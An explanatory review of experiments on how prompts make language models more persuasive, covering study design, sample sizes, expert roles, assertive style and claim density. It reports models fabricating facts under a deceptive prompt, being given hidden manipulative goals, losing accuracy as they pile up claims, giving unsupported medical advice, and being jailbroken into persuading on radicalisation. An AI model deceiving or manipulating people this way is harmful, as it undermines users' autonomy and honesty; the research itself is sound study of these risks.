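# Prompting Strategies That Raise Language-Model Persuasiveness

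## How a persuasion prompt is tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. A chatbot's operator can give the model written instructions before a conversation starts, and the user normally does not see them. A persuasion prompt is an instruction to move the user towards a stated position, such as that the minimum wage should rise. It may also prescribe a method, for example arguing from evidence, telling a story, or asking for the user's views before responding to them.

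Research on persuasion prompts grew quickly after ChatGPT was released in 2022. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments from politics, public health, marketing and charitable giving, and lists five things that affect how persuasive a system is: the prompt, the model's capability, whether it produces a single text or holds a conversation, whether a label tells readers that a machine wrote the text, and personalisation, which means giving the model information about the listener so that it can tailor its argument.

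A few prompts recur across the experiments. The plain prompt states the goal but no strategy. The information prompt tells the model to argue using many facts and a lot of evidence. The combined prompt, which the papers call "Mega", describes several strategies and lets the model choose among them.

### Prompting, training and the cost of a weak test

Training a model for persuasion is a heavier intervention than prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of training. Supervised fine-tuning adjusted the model's parameters to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had strongly shifted people's views in an earlier experiment. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each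 turn, it selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. On two open-source Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points of attitude change, while fine-tuning added 0.26, which was not distinguishable from zero. Both methods require a large set of past conversations and some engineering, while writing a prompt requires neither, so more people can do it.

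Testing a model with a poor prompt gives too low a score for how persuasive it can be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the remedy capability elicitation, in which evaluators look for the score the model could reach with as much extra effort, including prompting, as a motivated bad actor would spend. If they skip this step, a developer may release a model with safeguards that fit the low score, and someone may then find a better technique. The paper concedes that elicitation has no natural stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. Prompt quality is also hard to judge from published studies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, could check whether researchers had described their prompting but could not measure its quality.

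A persuasion score measures a model and a prompt together. Evaluators can try several prompts to learn how much the score depends on the wording.

### The experiment, step by step

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow what is now the usual design. Adults in the UK sign up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They pass a short writing test and read on a consent form that they may talk to an AI model. Each participant then receives one political issue, rates their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in a text box.

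Next, a computer randomly assigns the participant to either the control group or a persuasive model. In the second case, it also randomly selects the model and one of eight prompts. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and stubbornness, so a difference that appears afterwards can be attributed to the treatment.

Analyses without this step provide much weaker evidence about strategies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used a model to rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Suggestions to take concrete action were associated with larger shifts in attitude, but they warn against reading this as cause and effect, because the persuading model may change its tactics once a listener seems receptive.

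Some participants read a static message of about 200 words, which they cannot reply to. Most hold a conversation of two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more effective than the static message with GPT-4o and 52% more effective with GPT-4.5, so a fair comparison of prompts must use the same format for each.

Control groups do different things in different studies, and the size of the reported effect varies accordingly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group chat with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics, which rules out the possibility that merely talking to a machine changes people's answers. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video. In Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language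 Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the control group read information cards that already favoured one side. A five-point effect measured against these cards is more impressive than the same effect measured against a chat about recycling.

Afterwards everyone rates the same three statements again. With the scale turned so that higher numbers mean closer to the model's position, the calculation is a subtraction:

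persuasive effect = mean final rating in the persuaded group − mean final rating in the control group

If the persuaded group ends at 60 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 points. The control group is needed because people's ratings drift when they answer the same question twice, so a persuaded person's change from first to second rating includes that drift as well as any effect of persuasion. Much of the spread in final ratings comes from where people started, so a regression that accounts for the first rating estimates the same effect more precisely.

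If one prompt leads more hostile participants to quit after assignment than another does, it will look more persuasive than it is. In the British experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis on the assumption that these people had not changed their minds at all. The second rating follows within minutes, so it measures only the immediate effect. When the team went back to participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of that effect remained.

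### Better than nothing, or better than the plain prompt?

A prompt can be far more persuasive than no persuasion at all and still work no better than simply asking the model to persuade. Reports often conflate these two comparisons. The claim that "prompting the model to use evidence changed people's minds" may mean only that the model was persuasive, not that the instruction to use evidence helped.

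In Chen and colleagues' study, the information prompt raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 19.6 percentage points over the unrelated video. The plain prompt raised it by 21.0 points. Each figure has a standard error of 1.1 points, so both prompts clearly worked, but neither clearly worked better than the other. If the study had compared the information prompt only with the video, readers could have credited the whole gain to arguing with facts.

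To claim that a strategy helps, then, researchers need a group that received the plain prompt. They also need to say how they express the gain. In the British experiments, for instance, the plain prompt had an effect of 8.34 points and the information prompt one of 10.60. The absolute gain is

10.60 − 8.34 = 2.26 percentage points

and the relative gain is

2.26 / 8.34 = 0.27, or 27%.

The 2.26-point and 27% figures are both correct, but they leave very different impressions. An average listener who would have scored 50 without persuasion ends at about 58.3 under the plain prompt and 60.6 under the information prompt. The 27% is the increase relative to the plain prompt's effect, so it depends heavily on the size of that effect. The same 2.26 points would be a 75% gain on an effect of 3 points and an 11% gain on an effect of 20. Relative gains are therefore hard to compare across studies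 with different control groups, issues or outcome scales.

The meaning of a percentage point depends on the outcome being measured. On an agreement scale, it is one step out of 100 in a person's rating. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as the share of supporters in the tuition example, it is one person in a hundred. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points on the agreement scale to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

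### How many people it takes

The two comparisons also differ greatly in cost. For two groups of equal size, the number of people that a study needs in each is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where δ is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people in the same group differ from one another. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists.

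Take σ to be 20 points, which is an assumption but a reasonable one for a scale from 0 to 100. To detect a 10-point effect against a control group, a study needs about 63 people per group. To detect a 2-point difference between two prompts it needs

n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 4 = 1,568

or about 1,570 people per group, and for a 1-point difference about 6,270. The difference enters the formula squared, so halving it quadruples the bill. If σ describes the raw spread of final ratings, adjusting for the first rating brings the numbers down: with a correlation of 0.7 between the two ratings, it roughly halves them. That still leaves hundreds or thousands of people for every prompt in the comparison.

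Suppose a study has 100 people per prompt, and one prompt is truly 2 points better than another. With σ at 20, the study can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points, nearly the whole effect of the plain prompt in Britain. It will usually find no significant difference. When it does find one, the estimated gap will be at least 5.5 points, almost three times the true gap, and will occasionally be in favour of the worse prompt. Comparing more prompts also produces more false positives. Eight prompts form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce 1.4 significant differences on average.

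Small studies can show that a model persuades, but they cannot rank prompts, which is much harder. The British experiments had 76,977 participants in all, enough to estimate the information prompt's advantage over the plain prompt at between 1.84 and 2.75 points in a direct comparison. Yes-or-no outcomes require even larger samples, because σ can reach 50 points when opinion splits evenly. The 2026 study of political action planned for 1,000 people per strategy, which by the same formula is enough to reliably detect differences of about 6 points in the worst case.

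### What to measure

The strongest evidence that a prompt persuades is what people do after the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, measured the share of a £1 bonus that participants gave away, and other experiments count signatures on real petitions. Behaviour is usually what a campaign or a fraudster wants to change, and attitudes are a poor guide to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a model and prompt moved opinion about a petition and how many people signed. But these acts are small commitments, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to change their diet or accept a vaccine.

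The next measure is attitude change compared with a control group. It relies on what participants report minutes after the conversation, but it does measure a change in their own views.

As Noels and colleagues point out, readers can find an argument well made without changing their minds, so their ratings of how convincing a text is do not measure whether it persuaded them. Their survey includes a study in which Matz and colleagues wrote messages to fit people's psychological profiles. The messages had smaller and less consistent effects on willingness to pay or donate than on perceived persuasiveness. Ratings can help researchers choose which texts to test, but researchers should not use them to decide which strategy works.

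Scores from another model are the weakest evidence that a prompt persuades. They are popular because they cost almost nothing, but Durmus and colleagues, also in the survey, found that they correlated poorly with actual shifts in human attitudes. Simulated listeners have a similar weakness. In work by Doudkin and colleagues, simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would substantially increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but human participants showed no significant change. Kong and colleagues got better results from a scoring model trained on real debt repayments. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts, which is encouraging, but the experts' scores are also ratings, not measured changes in attitude or behaviour.

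### Willingness and skill

A prompt can raise the average effect without improving the model's arguments. Models sometimes refuse to persuade, or present both sides when told to defend one, and a different wording may only make them comply more often. For example, one prompt might shift opinions by 10 points, with the model always complying. Another might shift them by 12 points when the model complies, but the model refuses in a quarter of conversations, and those have no effect. The second prompt averages 9 points, so it looks worse even though it produces better arguments.

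Studies report a compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model took on the persuasion task. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 100% in their first experiment and a single refusal in their second, where Claude discussed both sides with one participant, so refusals cannot explain the differences between prompts in their data. The rate could matter much more on harmful topics. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduces a test that uses simulated listeners and an automated judge to measure only whether a model tries to persuade. Many models often tried even on subjects such as radicalisation, and jailbreaking (using tricks to get round a model's safeguards) could make them more willing.

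How often a model uses a tactic also doesn't show whether the tactic works. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, which bypass a person's reasoning. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting tactics in the transcripts can confirm that the model followed its prompt, but measuring the prompt's effect on listeners requires comparing them with a control group.

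## Expert roles, named rhetorical devices and speaking style

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an experiment by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether newer and larger models are more persuasive. Because a model's persuasiveness can depend on its instructions, they had each model write with four different prompts, and so also compared how well the prompts worked on human readers.

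### Anthropic's four prompts

The team picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to hold fixed views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for 56 in total. Five Claude models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus, wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Three human participants per claim did the same, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. In all, 3,832 people took part.

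The four prompts gave the models these instructions:

- The compelling-case prompt asked for an argument that would win over readers who were undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- The expert prompt cast the model as an expert persuasive writer and told it to mix three classical appeals, called ethos, pathos and logos.
- The logical-reasoning prompt asked the model to justify the claim with convincing logic.
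- The deceptive prompt left the model free to invent facts, statistics and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers per argument. The study measured attitude change, but only for static messages and only minutes after the first rating.

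Of the four prompts Anthropic tested, the deceptive one was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, which puts the expert prompt below the logical one. Anthropic's written ranking omits the compelling-case prompt, the closest of the four to a simple request to persuade, so it does not show whether any of the other three beat such a request.

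The ranking of the prompts is also uncertain. Prompts worked differently on different models, and the significance tests compared models and human writers after averaging over all four prompts, so no test compared the prompts with each other. A rough calculation shows how small a difference between prompts the study could have detected. If each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt, every pairing of model and prompt had 56 arguments and 168 readers. Most readers moved by one step or not at all, so the calculation assumes that the changes had a standard deviation of one step. With 168 readers per prompt, a study can reliably detect a gap of about 0.31 steps. Pooling the five models gives 840 readers per prompt and a detectable gap of about 0.14 steps. The scale has six steps from end to end, so these gaps equal about 5 and 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The information prompt's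 advantage in Britain was 2.26 points, a difference that Anthropic's study could barely have detected with all its models pooled and would usually have missed in any single model.

In the control condition, participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their scores stayed near zero. This makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't rule out drift in less settled opinions, such as those about space ethics. Anthropic also concedes that some participants may have reported a shift because they thought the researchers wanted one. Both problems would inflate the scores of all four prompts by similar amounts, so they cast more doubt on whether Claude persuades people than on how the prompts rank.

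Anthropic suggests that the deceptive prompt did well because people do not always check what they read. But the prompt allowed the model to make things up without requiring it to, and it also mentioned statistics and sources, which the logical-reasoning prompt did not. Readers may have responded to evidence that looked specific, whether or not it was true. Later work more directly tested a prompt that told the model to fabricate.

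The averaging also affects the study's best-known result, that Claude 3 Opus scored slightly below the human writers, with no statistically significant difference. The model's score is a mean over four prompts of unequal strength, so it could have scored higher with only the strongest prompt.

### What the expert prompt mixed together

Aristotle used the terms ethos, pathos and logos for three means of persuasion. Ethos relies on the speaker's character and credibility, pathos on the audience's emotions, and logos on the reasoning itself. One of Anthropic's claims was that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. A writer arguing for this claim might use ethos by citing the experience of psychiatrists who treat lonely patients, or pathos by telling a story about a teenager grieving for a deleted chatbot. A writer using logos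 might argue that countries already regulate other products that create dependence, and that companions belong in the same class.

Ethos is an awkward fit for a model writing an anonymous 250-word text. The model has no career or reputation to point to, so it must rely on someone else's authority or invent its own.

The expert prompt combined a role with three rhetorical appeals, so its low rank could have several causes. The role may have had no effect while the emotional language put readers off. Or the role may have helped, but less than the appeals hurt. Logos may also have worked well but had less room, because pathos took up space that a short argument could have used for evidence.

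Separating the effect of an expert role from that of rhetorical appeals takes four groups: one with neither, one with only the role, one with only the appeals, and one with both. Every participant counts towards both questions, so this design needs fewer people than two separate experiments. With a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers could reliably detect a 2-point effect of each with about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in all. Testing whether the role adds 2 points more when combined with the appeals would take about four times as many people.

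### Being an expert and being called one

Readers don't see the prompt, so unless the output mentions the assigned expert role, the role can make an argument more persuasive only by changing its text. Telling readers that an expert wrote the argument is a different treatment, which changes their beliefs about its source but not the text.

The survey by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment in which Teigen and colleagues tested labels of this kind by attributing arguments to an AI, an expert AI, a human or an expert human. Readers judged identical arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the label called the human an expert. In another study in the survey, Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. Labels can therefore matter, but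 neither result shows that a model writes better arguments when its prompt calls it an expert.

There is less evidence about the effect of the role itself. The survey covers work up to October 2025, and its discussion of persona and style relies on two experiments. Neither gave a model an expert role while keeping its style constant. In one, Yoon and colleagues built chatbots that represented UNICEF and Save the Children and asked for donations. Users rated the UNICEF bot slightly more persuasive. The researchers suspect that the Save the Children bot's more forceful tone was part of the reason. The bots therefore differed in both role and style, much as Anthropic's expert prompt changed both role and technique.

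In 2023 Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared role-playing GPT-4 with human experts on polarised American issues. Matching the model's rhetoric to the reader's party brought no consistent gain in persuasive impact over unmatched messages. Although the roles were partisan rather than expert, the result is a reason for caution about expecting much from a persona. In a three-week randomised trial of mindfulness exercises by Kumar and colleagues, a sociable agent increased people's engagement, but an agent that asked reflective questions did not. A persona can therefore affect whether people keep using a program, which may matter as much as attitude change to someone who designs a health app.

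### Hesitant and authoritative wording

Style is easier to isolate than a role, because a model can make the same recommendation in a hesitant or a confident voice. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an authoritative style with what linguists call powerless language, which included hesitations, polite forms and disclaimers about the chatbot's limitations. According to the survey by Noels and colleagues, users trusted the hesitant messages less, which made them less persuasive. The survey gives no effect size and doesn't specify whether persuasiveness means a rating of the messages or a change in users' attitudes, so the study is better evidence about trust than about persuasion.

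The hesitant version combined filler words, which carry little information, with disclaimers that the chatbot may be wrong. Someone who trusts the message less may be reacting sensibly to the disclaimers, and would perhaps not have minded the filler words. An operator who wants a persuasive chatbot can remove both, but users would then lose a useful warning.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) points in the same direction with a different kind of data. The researchers recorded whether people taking a quiz followed advice from a human or a model. Human persuaders used hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might" about 40% more often than the models did. The paper offers this as a plausible explanation for the models' success, since earlier research suggests that people trust confident and emphatic speakers more. The study measured behaviour,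 but it did not randomly assign hedging, and humans and models differ in many other ways.

Shin and colleagues came closer to testing style by itself. They had ChatGPT rewrite consumers' complaints to be clearer and more professional, which made evaluators more likely to offer compensation. The study measured decisions about requests rather than attitudes, and the clearer versions may have had better organised reasons as well as a better tone. Still, the complainants' cases stayed the same, so the result is decent evidence that wording alone can matter.

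### An assertive robot

*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of a personality in a prompt, and also one of the smallest. It had GPT-3.5 play a social robot that tries to get an elderly patient to a physiotherapy session. The patient's four lines were the same every time: he is not in the mood, he still does not want to go, his knee hurts, and finally he thinks he has the flu. Any difference between the dialogues therefore came from the prompt or from chance in the model's output.

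The team generated 14 dialogues. Some prompts gave the robot an expressive personality, described as outgoing and enthusiastic. Others gave it an assertive personality, described as stating its opinion clearly and confidently without much aggression. Some prompts supplied facts about the patient or physiotherapy. The assertive instruction produced more direct calls to come to the session, though the model sometimes made these without it.

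In July 2024, 27 people in Switzerland rated five of the dialogues. They rated persuasiveness on a single seven-point item, which was whether the robot would have convinced them in the patient's position. The study did not measure attitude change or whether any patient attended therapy.

The personality prompts had no direct effect on persuasiveness. They had an indirect one, which runs in two stages: the prompts made the messages seem more assertive and more expressive, and messages that seemed so also received higher marks for persuasiveness. In standardised coefficients, the calculation is

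0.323 × 0.735 + 0.288 × 0.175 ≈ 0.29

where the first product is the path through assertiveness and the second the path through expressiveness. Assertiveness carries over four fifths of the total.

The second stage is much weaker evidence than the first. The same person rated each message for both assertiveness and persuasiveness, so a rater who liked a message would tend to rate it higher on both. The scales also overlap, because the four assertiveness items include whether the message is motivating and whether its level of assertiveness is appropriate. A rater who found a message motivating would be unlikely to call it unpersuasive. The coefficient of 0.735 may largely reflect this overlap.

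The study also cannot isolate the effect of telling a model to be assertive, because raters saw one dialogue with the expressive personality and one with both personalities, but none with the assertive personality alone. Each condition consisted of a single transcript. The team later generated every dialogue 100 more times with the same model and found that the new versions shared much of their vocabulary with the originals, but this overlap does not show that they persuade equally well. In every dialogue, the robot stopped urging the patient to attend once he mentioned the flu, so a fifth of the 675 ratings concern messages that made no attempt to persuade.

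All 27 raters had been through physiotherapy and 26 described the experience as positive, so they were not a difficult audience. An assertive message may work very differently on people who oppose what it recommends.

The study does show a risk of assertiveness that a persuasion score would not measure. The dialogue with both personalities was one of three in which the model strongly recommended an adapted session to a patient with knee pain, although nothing in the prompts indicated that exercise would help the knee. Vonschallen and colleagues note that such advice could harm a real patient.

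### Rebutting the other side, and asking for more

A prompt can also prescribe the structure of an argument. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had models pick the better of two arguments and explain the choice. According to Noels and colleagues, prompts for contrastive explanations, which argue against the rejected argument as well as for the chosen one, produced significantly more persuasive texts than prompts for support alone. Elaraby and colleagues' explanation is that weakening the alternative makes the choice easier to accept.

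Rebuttals tend to make a text longer, and longer texts may do better for other reasons, so the researchers also compared explanations whose lengths were within 20% of each other. The outcome was a ranking of the explanations by persuasiveness, with GPT-4 scoring the larger data sets. This ranking does not measure attitude change, and a rebuttal may work differently on readers who have not heard the opposing argument before. The British experiments did measure attitudes, and a prompt based on debating techniques changed them less than the information prompt did.

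The simplest instruction is to be more persuasive. Pauli and colleagues told models to rewrite short texts, including donation appeals, to make them more or less persuasive while keeping the same message. Both the persuasiveness and the length of the texts changed. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was less able to adjust its language than the larger ones. This research examines how persuasive the language is, not how much it changes readers' attitudes.

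The finding still helps interpret Anthropic's ranking. The expert and deceptive prompts both included an instruction to make the argument maximally convincing, and the other two did not. Part of the deceptive prompt's lead could therefore come from that instruction. The expert prompt still did worse than the prompt for plain logical reasoning, so the instruction was not enough to make up for whatever held the expert prompt back.

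### Techniques in a text and effects on a reader

Getting a model to use a technique is not difficult. Models use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks for persuasion, as Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found in an April audit of everyday conversations. They took 40 questions from four forums on Reddit, covering mental health, marketing, politics and explanations of everyday puzzles. A model played the user in 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling anecdotes. Five models answered, once with minimal instructions and once with a persuasion prompt:

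40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations

With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (choosing a favourable angle) in 34.3%. Mental health was the exception, where over half of the replies used encouragement.

The persuasion prompt called the model an expert in simplifying complex information and told it to convince the user that its answer was correct. With this prompt, every model except Qwen3 increased its use of at least one technique by more than 20 percentage points. Across the models, framing rose by 18.4 points and logical appeal by 8.4. Reflective thinking, in which the model invites users to examine their own reasoning, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. The prompt again combined an expert role with a request to persuade, so the audit does not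 show which one caused the shift.

None of these figures measures persuasion, because the simulated users had no measured opinion for the replies to change. When nearly every reply contains a technique, the presence of one can't distinguish replies that change minds from replies that don't. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves warn that a message with an identifiable technique need not be persuasive. A logical appeal can rest on a premise the reader rejects, and encouragement can sound patronising. Even a technique that works may contribute little to the average. Suppose that a reply with a logical appeal moves people 2 points further than a reply without one. Using it in 8.4% more of the replies would raise the average effect by only

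0.084 × 2 = 0.17 points

which no persuasion experiment of ordinary size could detect.

The labels are also imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five audited models, assigned them, and only 58% of its labels on a test set matched those of human annotators, even though a match with either of two annotators counted as correct. It could label at most three techniques per reply, so when one technique becomes more prominent, another can drop out of the count while remaining in the text. This may explain some of the fall in reflective thinking.

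## What the information prompt changes: claims, speed and accuracy

In the British experiments, models given the information prompt made far more factual claims than models given other prompts, and a smaller share of those claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the prompt is persuasive because it produces more claims. Their data fit this explanation fairly well, but neither these experiments nor a later one with champion debaters varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

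### Counting and checking the claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could look up, such as a figure for hospital waiting times, rather than a value judgment such as "Everyone deserves decent care." Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 668,823 messages that models had sent in about 91,000 conversations, or about 0.7 claims per message. Information density is the number of these claims a model makes in one conversation.

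A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links to its sources. The researchers treated a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87, and their accuracy scores correlated with the search model's at r = 0.84, so the humans and models largely agreed about which messages contained more claims and which were more accurate. But the correlation for claim counts would be just as high if GPT-4o had counted twice as many claims as the humans in every message, and that error would halve the estimated persuasive effect of each claim.

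The test was also easy in two ways. The team chose messages whose claim counts and accuracy were spread evenly across the range, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made fewer and more accurate claims than the newer models in the experiments. The procedure may work less well on a model that produces dozens of obscure statistics.

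As a second check, participants rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot from the conversation. Across prompts, this rating correlated with attitudes even more strongly than the claim count did, at 0.90. Unlike the claim count, it does not depend on how a model identifies claims. But people who have just changed their minds have a reason to say they learned something, so the rating may partly result from persuasion.

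### What an extra claim seems to be worth

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change (95% interval: 0.23 to 0.38).

The correlation between claims and persuasion is much less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues put it at 0.76 in the July 2025 preprint, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, and at 0.77 in the later, accepted version, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. These intervals are compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. They are so wide because the correlation compares only eight prompts, even though the experiments had tens of thousands of participants.

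Another analysis used an algorithm to predict how many claims each combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation would produce, then tested how well these predictions accounted for differences in persuasiveness. Information density explained 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. These percentages measure how well information density predicts persuasiveness, so they would be just as high if something that accompanies claims did the persuading.

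The figure of 0.30 points per claim also works better for small numbers of claims than for large ones. In the second round of the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the plain prompt, which predicts a gain of

6.4 × 0.30 = 1.9 points

and the actual gain was 2.65. In the third experiment, with newer models, the difference was 17.5 claims. This predicts a gain of 5.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.8, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.7. The twentieth claim apparently adds less than the fifth.

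The third experiment's results for individual models show how weak the link is. Each cell of this table gives the number for the other seven prompts, followed by the number for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
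| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model made roughly three times as many claims with the information prompt, but the gain in persuasion ranged from 1.9 to 5.0 points. Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 under either kind of prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, Grok-3's 22 extra claims should have added 6.7 points, but they added only 2.8.

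### Why the claims may not be the cause

The experiments randomly assigned prompts, not claims, so a difference in results between two prompts is a causal effect of the prompts. The 0.30 points are the effect of a claim only if the prompts influence people through the number of claims and nothing else, which is unlikely. A conversation with 28 claims will usually be longer than one with 9, and the model will probably sound more confident and seem more expert. Any of these could change a listener's mind even if the facts themselves matter little.

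The norms prompt raised the number of claims without raising persuasion. It tells the model to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree with the position. In the third experiment it produced about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 4 for the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 2.3 points more persuasive than the plain prompt, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive, with an interval from −1.8 to 0. Perhaps claims about what other people think persuade listeners less than claims about what a policy does.

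Using a reward model to pick among candidate replies raised the Llama models' persuasiveness by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Those claims account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else in the replies, such as better-chosen claims or a better response to what the listener had just written.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared models with human persuaders and found evidence against some of the rival explanations. When the analysis included both word count and claim count, claim count was more strongly associated with persuasion. The models used fewer emphatic words than the humans and also hedged less, but adjusting for emphasis and hedging did not reduce their lead. This counts against the quiz-advice study's suggestion that models persuade because they hedge less. However, such adjustments only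 cover features that researchers thought to measure, and apparent expertise is harder to count than hedging words. Chen and colleagues found no association between citing evidence and attitude change in conversations with newer models.

Even if claims cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade the listener a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The paper states that its data cannot separate these possibilities. The difference matters for writing prompts, because finding out what the listener cares about should help under the second explanation, while padding might work under the third.

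### A model held to human length and speed

A model can write several hundred words in the time a person needs for one sentence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested how much this matters by slowing a group of models to human speed and making them write less.

The researchers recruited the strongest human opponents they could find, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. These debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses for persuading people. The models used the information prompt, and listeners were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models won the first round comfortably.

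For the second round, 43 debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the model, read its prompt, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener. For any point in those conversations, they could also see what the model would have written in their place.

Without a cap, the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The cap aimed for 51 words and 92 seconds, to match the debaters' first-round replies. The delay was simple to impose, but models do not reliably keep to a word limit, so the team adjusted the limit in their instructions each day:

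new limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its new limit would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average to 51. In practice the capped replies averaged 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

The uncapped models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The capped models' lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is strong evidence that the models' advantage over expert humans depends on how much they write, how fast they write it, or both. Capped conversations lasted about as long as uncapped ones (6.4 and 6.5 turns), so people quitting sooner does not explain why the capped models had no lead.

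The cap is weaker evidence about claims. It cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, but it also removed over four fifths of the words and made people wait for each reply. At 92 seconds a turn, a typical listener waited nearly ten minutes in total. Listeners rated these conversations 6.4 points lower for enjoyment on a 100-point scale and 6.8 points lower for feeling understood. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each. The paper takes these larger drops as a sign that the cap mainly reduced information. That is reasonable, but people who are less persuaded will also tend to say that the arguments were weaker.

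Speed itself could make the models more persuasive, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections. If that were the main reason for the models' success, their effect should fade quickly once people have had time to reflect. The team surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the models had kept at least as large a share of their original effect. This makes it less likely that the models simply rushed people into agreement.

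Separating these explanations would take an experiment with at least four groups: long and short replies, each with and without a delay. To isolate the effect of factual claims, researchers would also have to compare replies of the same length, some full of facts and others arguing from principle.

### What the debaters' claims add

Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, a group's average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was about as good among the humans alone and among the models alone. This is the best evidence that the number of claims matters for human persuaders as well as models, but there were only 13 groups, and they also differed in skill, preparation and reply length.

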